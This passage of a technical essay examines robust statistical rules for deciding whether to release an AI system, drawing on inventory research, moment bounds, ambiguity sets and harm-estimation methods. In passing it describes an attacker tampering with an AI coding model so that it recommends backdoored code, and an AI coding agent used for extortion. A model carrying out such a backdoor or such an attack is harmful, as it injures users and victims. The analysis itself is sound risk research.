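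None of these orders is best under every distribution. In *Expected value of distribution information for the newsvendor problem*, Yue, Chen and Wang (2006) study the most a shop could save by learning the true distribution, which is the largest regret of its order. In the example, this is 486 for Scarf's order, 517 for the order based on a normal distribution and 463 for the order chosen to minimize it. Scarf's order costs at most 33% more than the best order for the true distribution, and the normal one at most 36% more.

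In *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, Perakis and Roels (2008) derive the order quantities that minimize maximum regret under several kinds of partial information about demand. They also find that a shop does well on this measure if it assumes the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the least to what the shop already knows. If the shop knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand, this is the normal distribution.

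These results are reassuring for shops, but they come from moderate service levels and, in Gallego and Moon's example, from a standard deviation of only 14% of the mean. Das and colleagues show that if demand can't be negative, Scarf's rule gives an order of zero when the service level is below σ²/(μ² + σ²), a threshold that rises as demand becomes more variable. For demand with a mean and a standard deviation of 50, the order jumps from 0 to 50 units at a service level of 50%, where the best order for exponentially distributed demand is 35. Wang, Glynn and Ye found the larger differences for exponential demand around this service level.

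Scarf's rule does not always set a larger reserve than a rule that assumes a particular distribution. In the AI example, its reserve is zero when the service level is below 96.2%. At 95%, each dollar in the reserve costs 5 cents a year. If there is no harm in 25 cases out of 26 and $260 million of harm in the remaining one, that dollar saves less than 4 cents on average. Under the worst distribution, the cheapest choice is therefore to hold no reserve, whereas a developer who assumed lognormal harm would hold about $38 million.

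At very high service levels, the order becomes much too large for most familiar distributions. Das and colleagues tested exponential, lognormal and Pareto demand, all with a mean and a standard deviation of 50. (Under a Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding a high level falls as a power of that level.) Their parameters give these orders:

| Demand | Order at a service level of 97% | Order at a service level of 99.998% |
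|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 175 | 541 |
| Lognormal | 169 | 1,080 |
| Pareto | 125 | 2,590 |
| Unknown (Scarf's rule) | 188 | 5,640 |

An order that is several times too large isn't necessarily several times as expensive. In the AI example with a service level of 99.9%, Scarf's reserve is $799 million, while the best reserve for lognormal harm is $519 million. If harm is lognormal, the annual cost, including expected uncovered harm, is about $1.09 million for the larger reserve and $0.99 million for the smaller one, so the excess caution adds about 10%. Under the worst distribution for each reserve, the larger one costs $1.59 million a year and the smaller one $1.74 million.

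The small losses found in stock-keeping are weak evidence that a robust release rule would also lose little. A reserve can be somewhat too large, but a release is either allowed or refused, and an unnecessary refusal loses the whole benefit of the system for as long as the refusal lasts.

### The heavy tail implied by the rule

Scarf's worst distribution changes with the order, but Das and colleagues describe a single distribution for which his order is always the best one. It is a version of Student's t-distribution, with all the probability below a certain level moved to zero. Its variance is infinite, so it does not itself belong to the mean-variance set. Far from the mean, the probability that it exceeds a level x is about

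σ² / (4(x − μ)²).

Doubling the distance from the mean divides this probability by four. Cantelli's bound on the probability of large harm is four times as high but falls at the same rate. A developer who applies the probability rule in effect assumes that catastrophes twice as large are still about a quarter as likely.

This assumption is strong compared with a normal distribution but fairly mild compared with the lognormal distribution in the example, where the probability of reaching $2 billion is about 4.5 times smaller than the probability of reaching $1 billion. The lognormal tail falls faster at higher amounts, so the gap between the two margins widens at very strict tolerances.

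Heavy tails of this kind occur in real data. Das and colleagues cite a study by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman of 24 datasets from fields such as physics, biology and engineering, which found that a power law described 17 of them reasonably well. They also cite data on book sales in Italy with tails so heavy that the variance would be infinite. Too few cases of large harm from AI have been recorded to tell how quickly the probability of harm falls as the harm gets larger.

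Scarf's rule corresponds to this particular tail because it uses the variance. Das and colleagues prove that if the shop knows the average of demand raised to some other power k above 1, instead of the variance, the probability that demand exceeds a high level falls roughly as that level to the power −k. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) finds a similar link for a broader class of measures of spread, including some that allow infinite variance.

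To find when the robust order is worthwhile, Das and colleagues mix each familiar distribution with the heavy-tailed one and calculate the share of the heavy-tailed distribution at which Scarf's order becomes cheaper. They find that this share drops quickly towards zero as the service level approaches 100%, so at high enough service levels a small suspicion of heavy tails is enough to justify the robust order. In the AI example, the share is still about 38% at a service level of 99.9%. The lognormal distribution used in that example already has a fairly heavy tail, and a developer who thinks this distribution is probably right would do better with the smaller reserve.

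Caution can also improve the result when data are scarce. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Engineering Design under Uncertainty*, Kapteyn, Willcox and Philpott designed an acoustic horn 500 times, each time from a small sample of its operating conditions. With five observations per sample, the worst 5% of designs based on the sample average reflected over 50% more sound than the best possible design. Robust designs did significantly better in some cases, but they guarded against different weightings of the observations, not against every distribution with a given mean and variance.

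### Worst-case probabilities for objects in motion

*Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (Loureiro and Cunis, 2026) is closer to the problem of setting a safety threshold than the work on stock is. It bounds the probability that a moving object enters a forbidden region when its starting point is uncertain. In the simplest case, the starting point lies on a line between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.05, and the object drifts outwards. The probability that it enters the region between 0.5 and 1 within one unit of time is at most about 31%.

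They also simulated 10,000 starting points from one smooth distribution with the same mean and variance, and the probability was 7.9%, about a quarter of the bound. They picked the smooth distribution arbitrarily, so the comparison shows how far a typical distribution in the set may be from the worst one, but it does not show which is closer to the truth.

Their second case is an uncontrolled object in orbit that might come near a satellite. The bound is about 62% if the moments are known exactly, and about 91% if each may be wrong by up to ±0.8%. This small error has a large effect because they specify the average squared position instead of the variance. Along one axis, the mean is 0.9754 and the average square is 1.0015, in scaled units, so the variance is only about 0.05. Errors of 0.8% in the mean and the average square can raise the variance by 46%.

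Some of the excess in Loureiro and Cunis's results comes from how they calculate the bound. For a region far from the object's expected path, the bound is 52%. They think the true value is considerably smaller, but showing this would take a finer, much slower calculation. Cantelli's bound is exact, so it has no such error. A developer who used a similar numerical method to trace harm through many steps of a simulation would have to check for this error.

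### Whether a two-point distribution is realistic

Wang, Glynn and Ye raise the same complaint about implausible worst-case distributions in stock-keeping. In a 2016 paper that Das and colleagues quote, they worry that a shop may protect itself against far-fetched cases but do badly in likelier ones. Das and colleagues reply that the order quantity is what matters in practice, and that the same quantity is also best for their heavy-tailed distribution, which is continuous above a certain level.

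The objection is reasonable for stock. In the earlier example, customers would buy exactly 80 or 180 units. Demand usually comes from many people who decide more or less separately, so amounts in between should be common, and a shop with some sales records could confirm this.

The case for assuming a single-peaked distribution is weaker for harm from AI, which could plausibly be modest in most years and catastrophic in rare ones. For example, the harm from an attack that disables a power grid could form a second peak, separate from the ordinary costs of fraud and repair work.

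The two exact amounts in the worst distribution are still implausible, but the decision in the example doesn't depend on them. Suppose that ordinary annual harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of about $8.4 million. With a probability of 0.105%, a catastrophe occurs instead, and its harm is equally likely to be any amount between $1 billion and $2 billion. This distribution is continuous and has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $50 million. The release still fails the threshold, because the 0.105% probability of catastrophe is just above the tolerance of 0.1%.

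To overturn the refusal, the developer would therefore need evidence against a separate group of rare catastrophes, not just against a two-point distribution. The mean and variance can't provide that evidence, because they are the same here as for the lognormal distribution, under which the release passes.

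## Where the mean and variance come from, and when they mislead

So far, the developer in our example has known the mean and standard deviation of the harm exactly. For a real AI system, someone has to estimate both from records of past incidents, simulations or expert judgement. Each of these sources is least reliable for very large harms, which have the greatest effect on the variance.

The quantity to estimate is the harm the release adds, which *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calls the incremental loss. Once the system is in use, nobody can observe the loss that would have occurred without it, and figures for total losses are too coarse to reveal a small increase. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The example's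 mean of $10 million would be less than a ten-thousandth of that.

### Records of past incidents

Insurers estimate ordinary losses from past claims. The reinsurance company Gen Re gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. About 2% of customers have a contained incident each year, costing $250,000 on average, so the insurer expects to pay $50 million. If 4,000 of these customers use the same AI coding assistant, an attacker could tamper with the underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event. Gen Re argues that nobody can estimate its probability and that the insurer can state only the maximum loss, which is $8 billion if each policy covers up to $2 million. Gen Re has a commercial interest in how insurers write their contracts, but its point about the missing records doesn't depend on that.

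A ceiling also limits the variance. If harm lies between zero and M and has mean μ, its variance is at most μ(M − μ), which it reaches when harm is always either zero or M. With a mean of $10 million and a ceiling of $8 billion, the standard deviation can't exceed about $283 million. But the insurer's ceiling comes from its contracts, and customers bear any loss above it. A release rule must account for harm to everyone, so it needs a ceiling on the total damage.

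Records are patchy even for existing kinds of attack. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Murray and colleagues found widely differing values for the same statistic and sometimes had to use data several years old, even though criminals change their methods quickly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month, with demands of up to $500,000. This case proves that such an attack is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate or an average loss.

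*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that tables of past AI losses will soon be out of date. It suggests simulating how customers would use a particular system and counting the failures. Two products built on the same model can fail very differently, so these tests are more informative about a single product than industry-wide records are. The developer needs a separate source for the cost of each failure.

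*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on past losses covers only the first group. Because harm is never negative, leaving out the other two groups lowers the estimated mean. It also lowers the estimated variance if events occur independently.

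Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate their probabilities and costs. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Repeating the process moves events from the third group of events to the second, but the estimates still leave out events nobody has thought of.

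### Models built from expert estimates

When records are missing, analysts can break a risk into parts and ask experts about each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does this for cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. A computer then repeats the multiplication many times, each time drawing random values from distributions fitted to these answers.

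In the companion study of cyber risks, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change the risk in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to answer as five invented experts.

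The human experts' answers produced a distribution so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulated values were below the mean. On the same scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. A tenfold difference could change the decision in our example, where the release passes if the mean harm is $1 million but not if it is $10 million.

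Much of the mean comes from the high end of each range. For quantities, the team fitted a PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert thinks a successful attack causes at least $1 million of damage, most likely $2 million and at most $20 million, the mean is $4.8 million. If the expert raises only the highest value, to $200 million, the mean rises to $34.8 million.

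The same effect probably distorted some of the study's results. In two of the nine scenarios, access to current AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the language model's ranges were narrower and less skewed than those in the estimates without AI, and cutting off the high end lowers the mean. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They also note that people find it hard to judge extreme events by intuition, and recommend modelling the tails separately.

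Jackson and colleagues propose combining expert opinion with data in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The analyst weights each opinion as if it were a certain number of observations. Suppose experts expect 10% of AI-written phishing messages to succeed, and a test of 100 messages finds 30 successes. If the opinion has the weight of 100 messages, the combined estimate is 20%, and if it has the weight of 900, the estimate is 12%. The weight matters a great deal when data are scarce. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are hard to validate because no objective data exist on when AI risks become intolerable. They illustrate the approach with phishing and suggest that the network output a probability for each of several risk levels, such as "high" or "intolerable". A developer would have to attach amounts of harm to these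 levels before calculating a mean and variance.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also recommends combining test results, incident reports and expert estimates in one model. It points out that building the model exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence even before anyone adds numbers. This use is more modest than supplying the inputs to a release rule and, for now, more realistic.

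### Uncertainty about the average harm

The simulations by Murray and colleagues describe uncertainty about the expected annual harm, so their standard deviation measures the spread of opinion about that expectation and isn't the σ in the release rule. The team notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Calculating that probability requires both the spread of opinion and the variation of actual harm around its expected value.

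We can see the difference in a standard insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues use as a starting point. Harmful events occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a random amount of damage Z. The yearly total has a mean of λE[Z] and a variance of λE[Z²]. If events happen once every 12.5 years on average (λ = 0.08) and their damage follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $125 million, the total has the same mean ($10 million) and standard deviation ($50 million) as in our example.

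Now suppose the experts are unsure about the rate and consider 0.04 and 0.12 equally likely. The expected annual harm is then either $5 million or $15 million, with a standard deviation of $5 million. The variance of the harm itself is the average variance under the two rates, 2,500, plus the variance of the expected harm, 25, so its standard deviation is about $50.2 million. A developer who mistakenly used $5 million as the standard deviation in the release rule would get a left-hand side of $168 million, far below the $1 billion limit, and would release the system. With the correct figure, the left-hand side is about $1.6 billion, so the system fails the rule.

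### What a sample can guarantee

Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, studied a decision-maker who has n independent observations instead of the exact moments. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution that meets two conditions:

- its mean lies within √γ₁ sample standard deviations of the sample mean;
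- its average squared distance from the sample mean is at most γ₂ times the sample variance.

Delage and Ye give formulas for γ₁ and γ₂ that depend on n and on an error probability δ chosen in advance. With these values, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. So if a system meets the threshold under every distribution in the set, the developer can have at least 1 − δ confidence that it meets the threshold under the true one. As n grows, γ₁ approaches 0 and γ₂ approaches 1, so the set shrinks towards the mean-variance set.

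Suppose the mean and standard deviation in our example are sample estimates, with γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.5. The true mean may then differ from the estimate by up to $5 million. The highest possible probability of $1 billion in harm is γ₂σ²/(ℓ − μ)², or 0.38%, compared with 0.254% when the moments are exact. For a limit on expected harm, only the condition on the mean matters. Ahadi and Paynabar (2026) explain in *Certifying Distributionally Robust Decisions from Projection Observations* that the worst-case expected harm is then μ + √γ₁σ, which is $15 million here.

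The guarantee requires a number of observations that is hard to reach when harm can be catastrophic. Delage and Ye assume that no outcome lies more than R standard deviations from the mean, and their formulas work only if the number of observations, n, is larger than R⁴. In the example, harm of $1 billion is 19.8 standard deviations above the mean. If that were the most harm the system could do, the developer would need more than 150,000 yearly observations.

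The observations must also come from the distribution the developer wants to know about. *Quantitative Statistical Robustness in Distributionally Robust Optimization Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2021) points out that if the data are contaminated, the sample mean and variance may not approach the true values, however many observations there are. Records are contaminated in this sense if they leave out unreported attacks or describe an older model.

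### A catastrophe missing from the record

Suppose the system in the example also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. This adds $10 million to the mean, doubling it, and raises the standard deviation from $50 million to about $3.2 billion. Yet there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe would not occur in 1,000 years of observation under constant conditions.

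In that case, the developer's estimates will probably be much too low, with a mean of about $10 million and a standard deviation of about $50 million. In the remaining 1% of cases, the catastrophe usually happens once in the 1,000 years, and the sample mean is then about $1 billion, which is about 50 times too high.

A robust rule doesn't protect against this error. With the estimated mean and variance, Cantelli's bound on the probability of $1 trillion in harm is about 1 in 400 million, but the true probability is 4,000 times higher. The bound fails because it holds only for distributions with that mean and variance, which the true distribution doesn't have.

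Knowing the true mean and variance would help with the $1 trillion catastrophe but would make the rule far too strict for the original threshold. With a mean of $20 million and a standard deviation of $3.2 billion, the best bound on the probability of at least $1 billion in harm is 2%, twenty times the tolerance. If the ordinary harm is lognormal, the actual probability is about 0.03%, so the release meets the threshold. The variance comes almost entirely from one very rare event, and the rule doesn't distinguish it from more frequent harms closer to the limit.

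### When the data cannot settle the question

A procedure that can only return "release" or "withhold" will sometimes return one that the data don't support. Ahadi and Paynabar's procedure can also return "unresolved". The best option is the one with the lowest mean plus standard deviation. The procedure finds all the means and variances that are consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level, and returns an option only if it is best for all of them. Otherwise it returns "unresolved". The probability of returning a wrong option is at most δ.

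The procedure can sometimes find the best option without a good estimate of its risk. In one of their examples, two options depend on two hidden factors, and the analyst can measure each factor but never both at once, so the correlation between them remains unknown. For some values of the means, the same option is best whatever the correlation is. For others, the best option changes when the correlation goes from −0.9 to +0.9, and the analyst cannot find out which option is best by collecting more data of the same kind.

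A developer with separate records of fraud and of damage to computer systems has a similar problem. With our earlier figures for these two harms, the left-hand side of the release rule is $1,590 million if they are uncorrelated and about $2,245 million if they always rise and fall together. If the harm limit were $2 billion, the developer could not tell whether the rule was met until someone collected data on both harms at the same time.

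Ahadi and Paynabar also prove that the third answer, "unresolved", is sometimes unavoidable. If two possible worlds produce identical data but require different decisions, any procedure with an error probability of at most δ in each must return "unresolved" with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Their procedure made no wrong decisions in 1,900 simulated runs, but its guarantees apply only to normally distributed data with repeated measurements, so they don't cover heavy-tailed data.

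The proof's reasoning also applies to worlds that produce almost identical data. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in a million chance per year of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A system without the risk of the catastrophe described above should pass, and a system with it should fail. Over 1,000 years, the two systems' records would differ only if the catastrophe happened, which has a probability of about 1%. A procedure that errs at most 5% of the time on either system must therefore return "unresolved" at least 89% of the time for the safe one. The regulator still needs a policy for unresolved systems.

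### Infinite variance and the dismal theorem

The catastrophe in the last example made the variance very large, but some distributions have infinite variance. One example is a Pareto distribution in which the probability of a loss greater than x falls as x^−1.5 for large x, which has a finite mean but an infinite variance. The developer can still calculate a variance from any sample, but it tends to grow as more data come in, because larger samples tend to include more extreme losses. With this exponent, a sample that is a thousand times larger typically has a variance about ten times as high.

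Real harm has an upper limit, if only because the world's wealth is limited, so its variance is finite. But for a heavy-tailed distribution, the variance depends mostly on that limit. With the same exponent, raising the limit a hundredfold makes the variance about ten times larger, although the probability of moderate harm hardly changes.

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a lack of data can itself create heavy tails. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution, but we have only ten observations to estimate its mean and standard deviation from. If we start with no strong opinion about either, our forecast for the next observation follows Student's t-distribution, which has a much heavier tail. The probability that it lies more than six sample standard deviations above the sample mean is about 1 in 7,000.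 If we knew the true mean and standard deviation, the probability of an observation more than six standard deviations above the mean would be about 1 in a billion.

Weitzman combined this kind of tail with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, the expected loss from climate change is infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has today to secure a little more consumption in the worst outcomes. He called this result the dismal theorem. Limiting how bad a catastrophe can be gives a finite answer, but Weitzman found that this answer depends heavily on the chosen limit.

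William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under narrow conditions. The tail must be sufficiently heavy, and the value of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and economists can weigh costs against benefits as usual. Nordhaus agreed with Weitzman that the choice of distribution matters a great deal.

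A threshold on P(H ≥ ℓ) avoids Weitzman's infinite loss, because a probability can't exceed 1 however large the harm is. But if the developer uses the variance to bound this probability and the variance is infinite, Cantelli's bound is 100% and the safety margin is infinite, so no system can pass using that bound, even if large harm is very unlikely. Markov's bound still works as long as the mean is finite.

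### A catastrophe that either happens or does not

Some catastrophes either cause a fixed harm L, with probability p, or don't happen. The mean harm is then pL and the variance is L²p(1 − p). A developer who knows L and the mean can calculate p, and therefore knows the whole distribution. The variance adds no information, so the robust rule isn't needed.

Usually p is uncertain, but the expected loss depends only on the average opinion about p. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a given period, so under its definition the spread of opinion does not affect the risk of a single catastrophe of known size.

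Suppose opinion about p has a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.0005, and the regulator's cut-off is 0.001. If the regulator compares the mean with the cut-off, the system passes by a factor of ten, whatever the standard deviation.

The spread can matter if the regulator demands a level of confidence, such as 95%, that p is below the cut-off. The regulator then needs to know how much of the weight of opinion could fall on values of 0.001 or more. The mean, standard deviation and cut-off are in the same proportion as the $10 million, $50 million and $100 million in the earlier example of harm that can't be negative, so the bounds are again 23.6% from Cantelli and 10% from Markov, which uses only the mean. As before, knowing the standard deviation hardly improves on the 10%.

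The system therefore fails a test that requires 95% confidence under every distribution of opinion with this mean and standard deviation. It would pass if the mean fell to 0.00005, whatever the standard deviation. It would also pass with the same mean if the standard deviation fell to about 0.0002, because Cantelli's bound would then be below 5%. So the standard deviation affects the decision only when it is small enough for Cantelli's bound to be lower than Markov's.

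Spread also matters when the same unknown probability applies year after year. The two panels of experts described earlier both gave an average of 1 in 1,000, one because all its experts gave that answer and the other because nine answered zero and one answered 1 in 100. Over 100 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% on the unanimous panel's estimate but only 6.3% on the divided panel's. The expected number of catastrophes is the same, but if the one pessimist is right, two or more catastrophes may well occur in the same century, which leaves more centuries with none.

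## Other ways to limit the set of distributions

If a developer knows only the mean and variance, the probability of $1 billion in harm could be anywhere from zero to 0.254%. The tolerance of 0.1% falls inside that range, so more knowledge could change the decision. The developer may also know something about the shape of the distribution, have a nominal distribution that is probably close to the truth, or have a long record without a catastrophe, and each of these gives a different ambiguity set.

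### Harm with a single peak

Suppose the developer is confident that the distribution of harm has one peak, with amounts becoming steadily less likely on either side of it. The one-sided form of an inequality named after Vysochanskij and Petunin then multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9:

P(H ≥ ℓ) ≤ (4/9) × σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

This bound holds for limits at least 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. In the example, it falls from 0.254% to 0.113%, so the release still narrowly fails. Solving for the limit gives the release rule μ + σ√(4/(9α) − 1) ≤ ℓ, and the left-hand side is about $1,063 million in the example. To pass, the system would need its standard deviation to fall from $50 million to $47 million, whereas the original rule requires a fall to $31.3 million.

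The bound is lower because a single-peaked distribution can't put probability on $1 billion without also putting some on the amounts between its peak and $1 billion. In the worst case, harm is about $7.5 million with probability 99.66%, and otherwise it is equally likely to be anything from $7.5 million to about $1.5 billion. Only a third of that range lies above the $1 billion limit.

At strict tolerances the safety margin is about a third smaller than Cantelli's, but it still grows as 1/√α. With a tolerance of 1 in a million, the lowest harm limit that passes is about $33 billion instead of $50 billion.

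The power-grid attack mentioned earlier could break this assumption by adding a second peak. The number of peaks also depends on the scale. Analysts often plot losses that vary this much on a logarithmic scale, where the worst distribution above has a second peak near $1.5 billion. Someone who assumes a single peak should therefore say whether they are measuring losses in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars.

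### A cap on harm

A cap above $1 billion doesn't lower Cantelli's bound. But if the distribution is also assumed to have a single peak, a cap can lower the bound, because the worst single-peaked distribution extends to $1.5 billion. If harm can't exceed $1.2 billion, the highest possible probability of reaching $1 billion is about 0.089%, and the release passes.

The highest cap that gives this result is about $1.26 billion. A developer would have to explain why harm could reach $1 billion but never $1.3 billion, and few arguments about AI are that precise.

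### Higher moments

The third moment is the average of H³. Because harm is never negative, Markov's inequality applies to H³ as well as to H and gives

P(H ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[H³] / ℓ³.

With amounts in millions of dollars, the release passes if the third moment is at most 1 million. For the lognormal distribution with the example's mean and standard deviation, the third moment is about 17.6 million. Learning this value wouldn't help the developer, because Cantelli's worst distribution has a third moment of only about 2.5 million, and a tiny chance of a far larger harm can make up the difference while leaving the mean and variance almost unchanged. Knowing a higher moment lowers the bound only if that moment is small, which depends largely on rare, large losses that samples usually miss.

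Kuhn and colleagues note that problems with several uncertain quantities and higher moments are generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly, although analysts can approximate the answer ever more closely. They also describe sets that restrict all the moments together, for example by requiring tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of $50 million, this requirement would push the probability of $1 billion in harm below 1 in 10⁸⁵, so the developer would be ruling out the catastrophe by assumption.

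### Relative entropy

The developer can start from a nominal distribution and include every distribution within some distance of it, called the radius of the set, instead of listing properties of the distribution. A common measure of this distance is relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, under the alternative distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities and the nominal ones. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

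For a threshold, only the probability of reaching the limit matters. If this is p₀ under the nominal distribution, the highest probability p within a radius r is the solution above p₀ of

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) = r.

In the table, the nominal distribution is the lognormal, which gives a 0.028% probability of $1 billion in harm. For several radii, the table shows the worst-case probability of that harm and how low the nominal probability would have to be for the release to pass.

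| Radius (nats) | Highest probability of $1 billion in harm | Nominal probability that would just pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.054% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.00056 | 0.10% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 0.001 | 0.13% | 1 in 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.51% | 1 in 60 million |

Kuhn and colleagues report that a robust threshold over such a set is equivalent to an ordinary threshold under the nominal distribution with a stricter tolerance. The last column illustrates this general result. The stricter tolerance shrinks very quickly once the radius exceeds the original tolerance.

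A radius of 0.00056 nats is tiny. If the true probability were 0.1%, each year of data would favour the true distribution over the lognormal one by only 0.00056 nats on average. It would take about 5,300 years to collect evidence of 20 to 1 for the true distribution.

A limit on expected harm works less well, because the highest mean harm around a lognormal distribution is infinite for every radius above zero. The lognormal tail falls slowly, so moving probability to very large harms uses up little of the radius. For example, a distribution within 0.00056 nats can have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of more than $1 trillion in harm, which alone adds over $30 million to the mean. Moving probability to still larger harms adds even more. Around an exponential distribution, whose tail falls faster, the highest mean is finite if the radius is small.

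These sets can also be too small, because every distribution in them gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under the nominal distribution. If the developer uses 1,000 years of records with no loss above $500 million as the nominal distribution, the worst-case probability of a $1 billion loss is zero at any radius.

Kuhn and colleagues describe a variant that swaps the two distributions in the formula and does allow new outcomes. This set can contain every distribution under which the observed record would not have been too unlikely. But the developer would still need the roughly 3,000 catastrophe-free years mentioned earlier to bring the worst-case probability down to 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

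### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move between two distributions. Kuhn and colleagues compare the distributions to piles of sand, and the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. For harm in dollars, each move is measured as the amount of probability moved times the dollars it moves, so shifting a 1 in 1,000 probability from $500 million to $1 billion counts as $500,000.

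Suppose harm has no upper limit and the loss is a convex function of it, so that its slope never decreases, and that the slope approaches but never exceeds some number L. For a radius of ρ dollars, the result is simple:

worst-case expected loss = nominal expected loss + ρL.

A radius of $1 million raises the mean harm in the example from $10 million to $11 million, and the expected harm above $1 billion from $0.22 million to $1.22 million. The slope of the loss needs a limit because the set includes distributions that move a very small probability very far. If the loss grew with the square of the harm, its worst-case expected value would be infinite.

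The threshold needs a separate calculation because its loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit and so isn't convex. For a given radius, P(H ≥ ℓ) rises most when the outcomes just below the limit are moved up to it. Under the lognormal distribution, harm between $519 million and $1 billion has a probability of 0.072%, and moving all of it to $1 billion takes a radius of about $226,000. The release therefore fails the threshold at any larger radius.

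The same set is much less sensitive to extreme catastrophes. A distribution that includes the unrecorded $1 trillion catastrophe from the previous section, with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, is $10 million away from one that doesn't. The set would include that distribution only if its radius were at least $10 million, which is the entire mean harm.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that limits the furthest distance any outcome moves instead of the average distance. The worst-case probability of reaching ℓ is then the nominal probability that the loss reaches ℓ or falls short of it by no more than the radius. In the example, the release passes for a radius of up to $481 million. But if the nominal distribution came from records with no loss above $100 million, even a radius of $800 million would exclude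 a loss of $1 billion.

They apply this to robotics. A program simulates many possible paths under the nominal distribution and counts how many come too close to danger, with a buffer proportional to the radius. If the count is too high, a cautious backup controller takes over. They tested this on models of a Formula 1 car and an F-16 fighter jet. An AI developer has no comparable simulator for the harm a release causes across society.

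### Contamination by an arbitrary fraction

In Peter Huber's model, the nominal distribution is right except for a fraction ε of cases, which can follow any distribution. ε could represent the chance that the developer's analysis has missed something important. The worst-case probability of reaching the limit is (1 − ε)p₀ + ε, so the example passes if ε is at most 0.072%.

The worst-case expected loss is

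(1 − ε) × nominal expected loss + ε × highest possible loss.

If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case mean is infinite for every ε above zero. If the highest possible harm is $100 trillion, an ε of 0.1% gives a worst-case mean of about $100 billion, nearly all of which comes from the assumed maximum. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a set formed only by deleting a fraction ε of the nominal distribution. In the example, deleting the mildest 0.1% of outcomes would raise the mean by at most $10,000.

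Chen and colleagues handle the case where the highest possible loss is infinite by restricting where the contamination can fall. They use part of the data to define a score for how unusual an outcome is, and the rest to find a region, called the bulk, that contains at least 1 − γ of the probability with a chosen confidence. The contamination may take any form inside the bulk, so the highest loss in the bulk replaces the highest possible loss in the formula. A separate term covers outcomes outside the bulk and requires a limit on a moment of the loss, such as its average square.

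Suppose the bulk in the example contains all harm up to the lognormal distribution's 99th percentile, which is $131 million. With 1% contamination, the first part of the formula gives about $8.3 million. This is below the nominal mean of $10 million because the 1% of outcomes outside the bulk account for 30% of the expected harm. The tail term adds at most about $7 million if contamination doesn't raise the average square of the harm. A catastrophe could raise it greatly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one generally can't determine that average from training data alone.

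The method also needs many observations to certify a large bulk. With 95% confidence and 1,000 observations for this step, the smallest tail it can certify is 4.3%. Reaching the example's tolerance of 0.1% would take about 1.8 million observations.

The method did well in Chen and colleagues' own tests, where the extremes were milder. They trained a model on house prices in eastern California and tested it on prices in the west. The method's average error was 13% lower than the best competing method's, which used a Wasserstein set, and its largest errors were about 10% lower. In a stock-keeping problem with heavy-tailed demand, the method gave the best balance between average cost and variability when 10% or 20% of the test data were contaminated. Without contamination, a large ε made it too cautious.

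### The radius as a judgement

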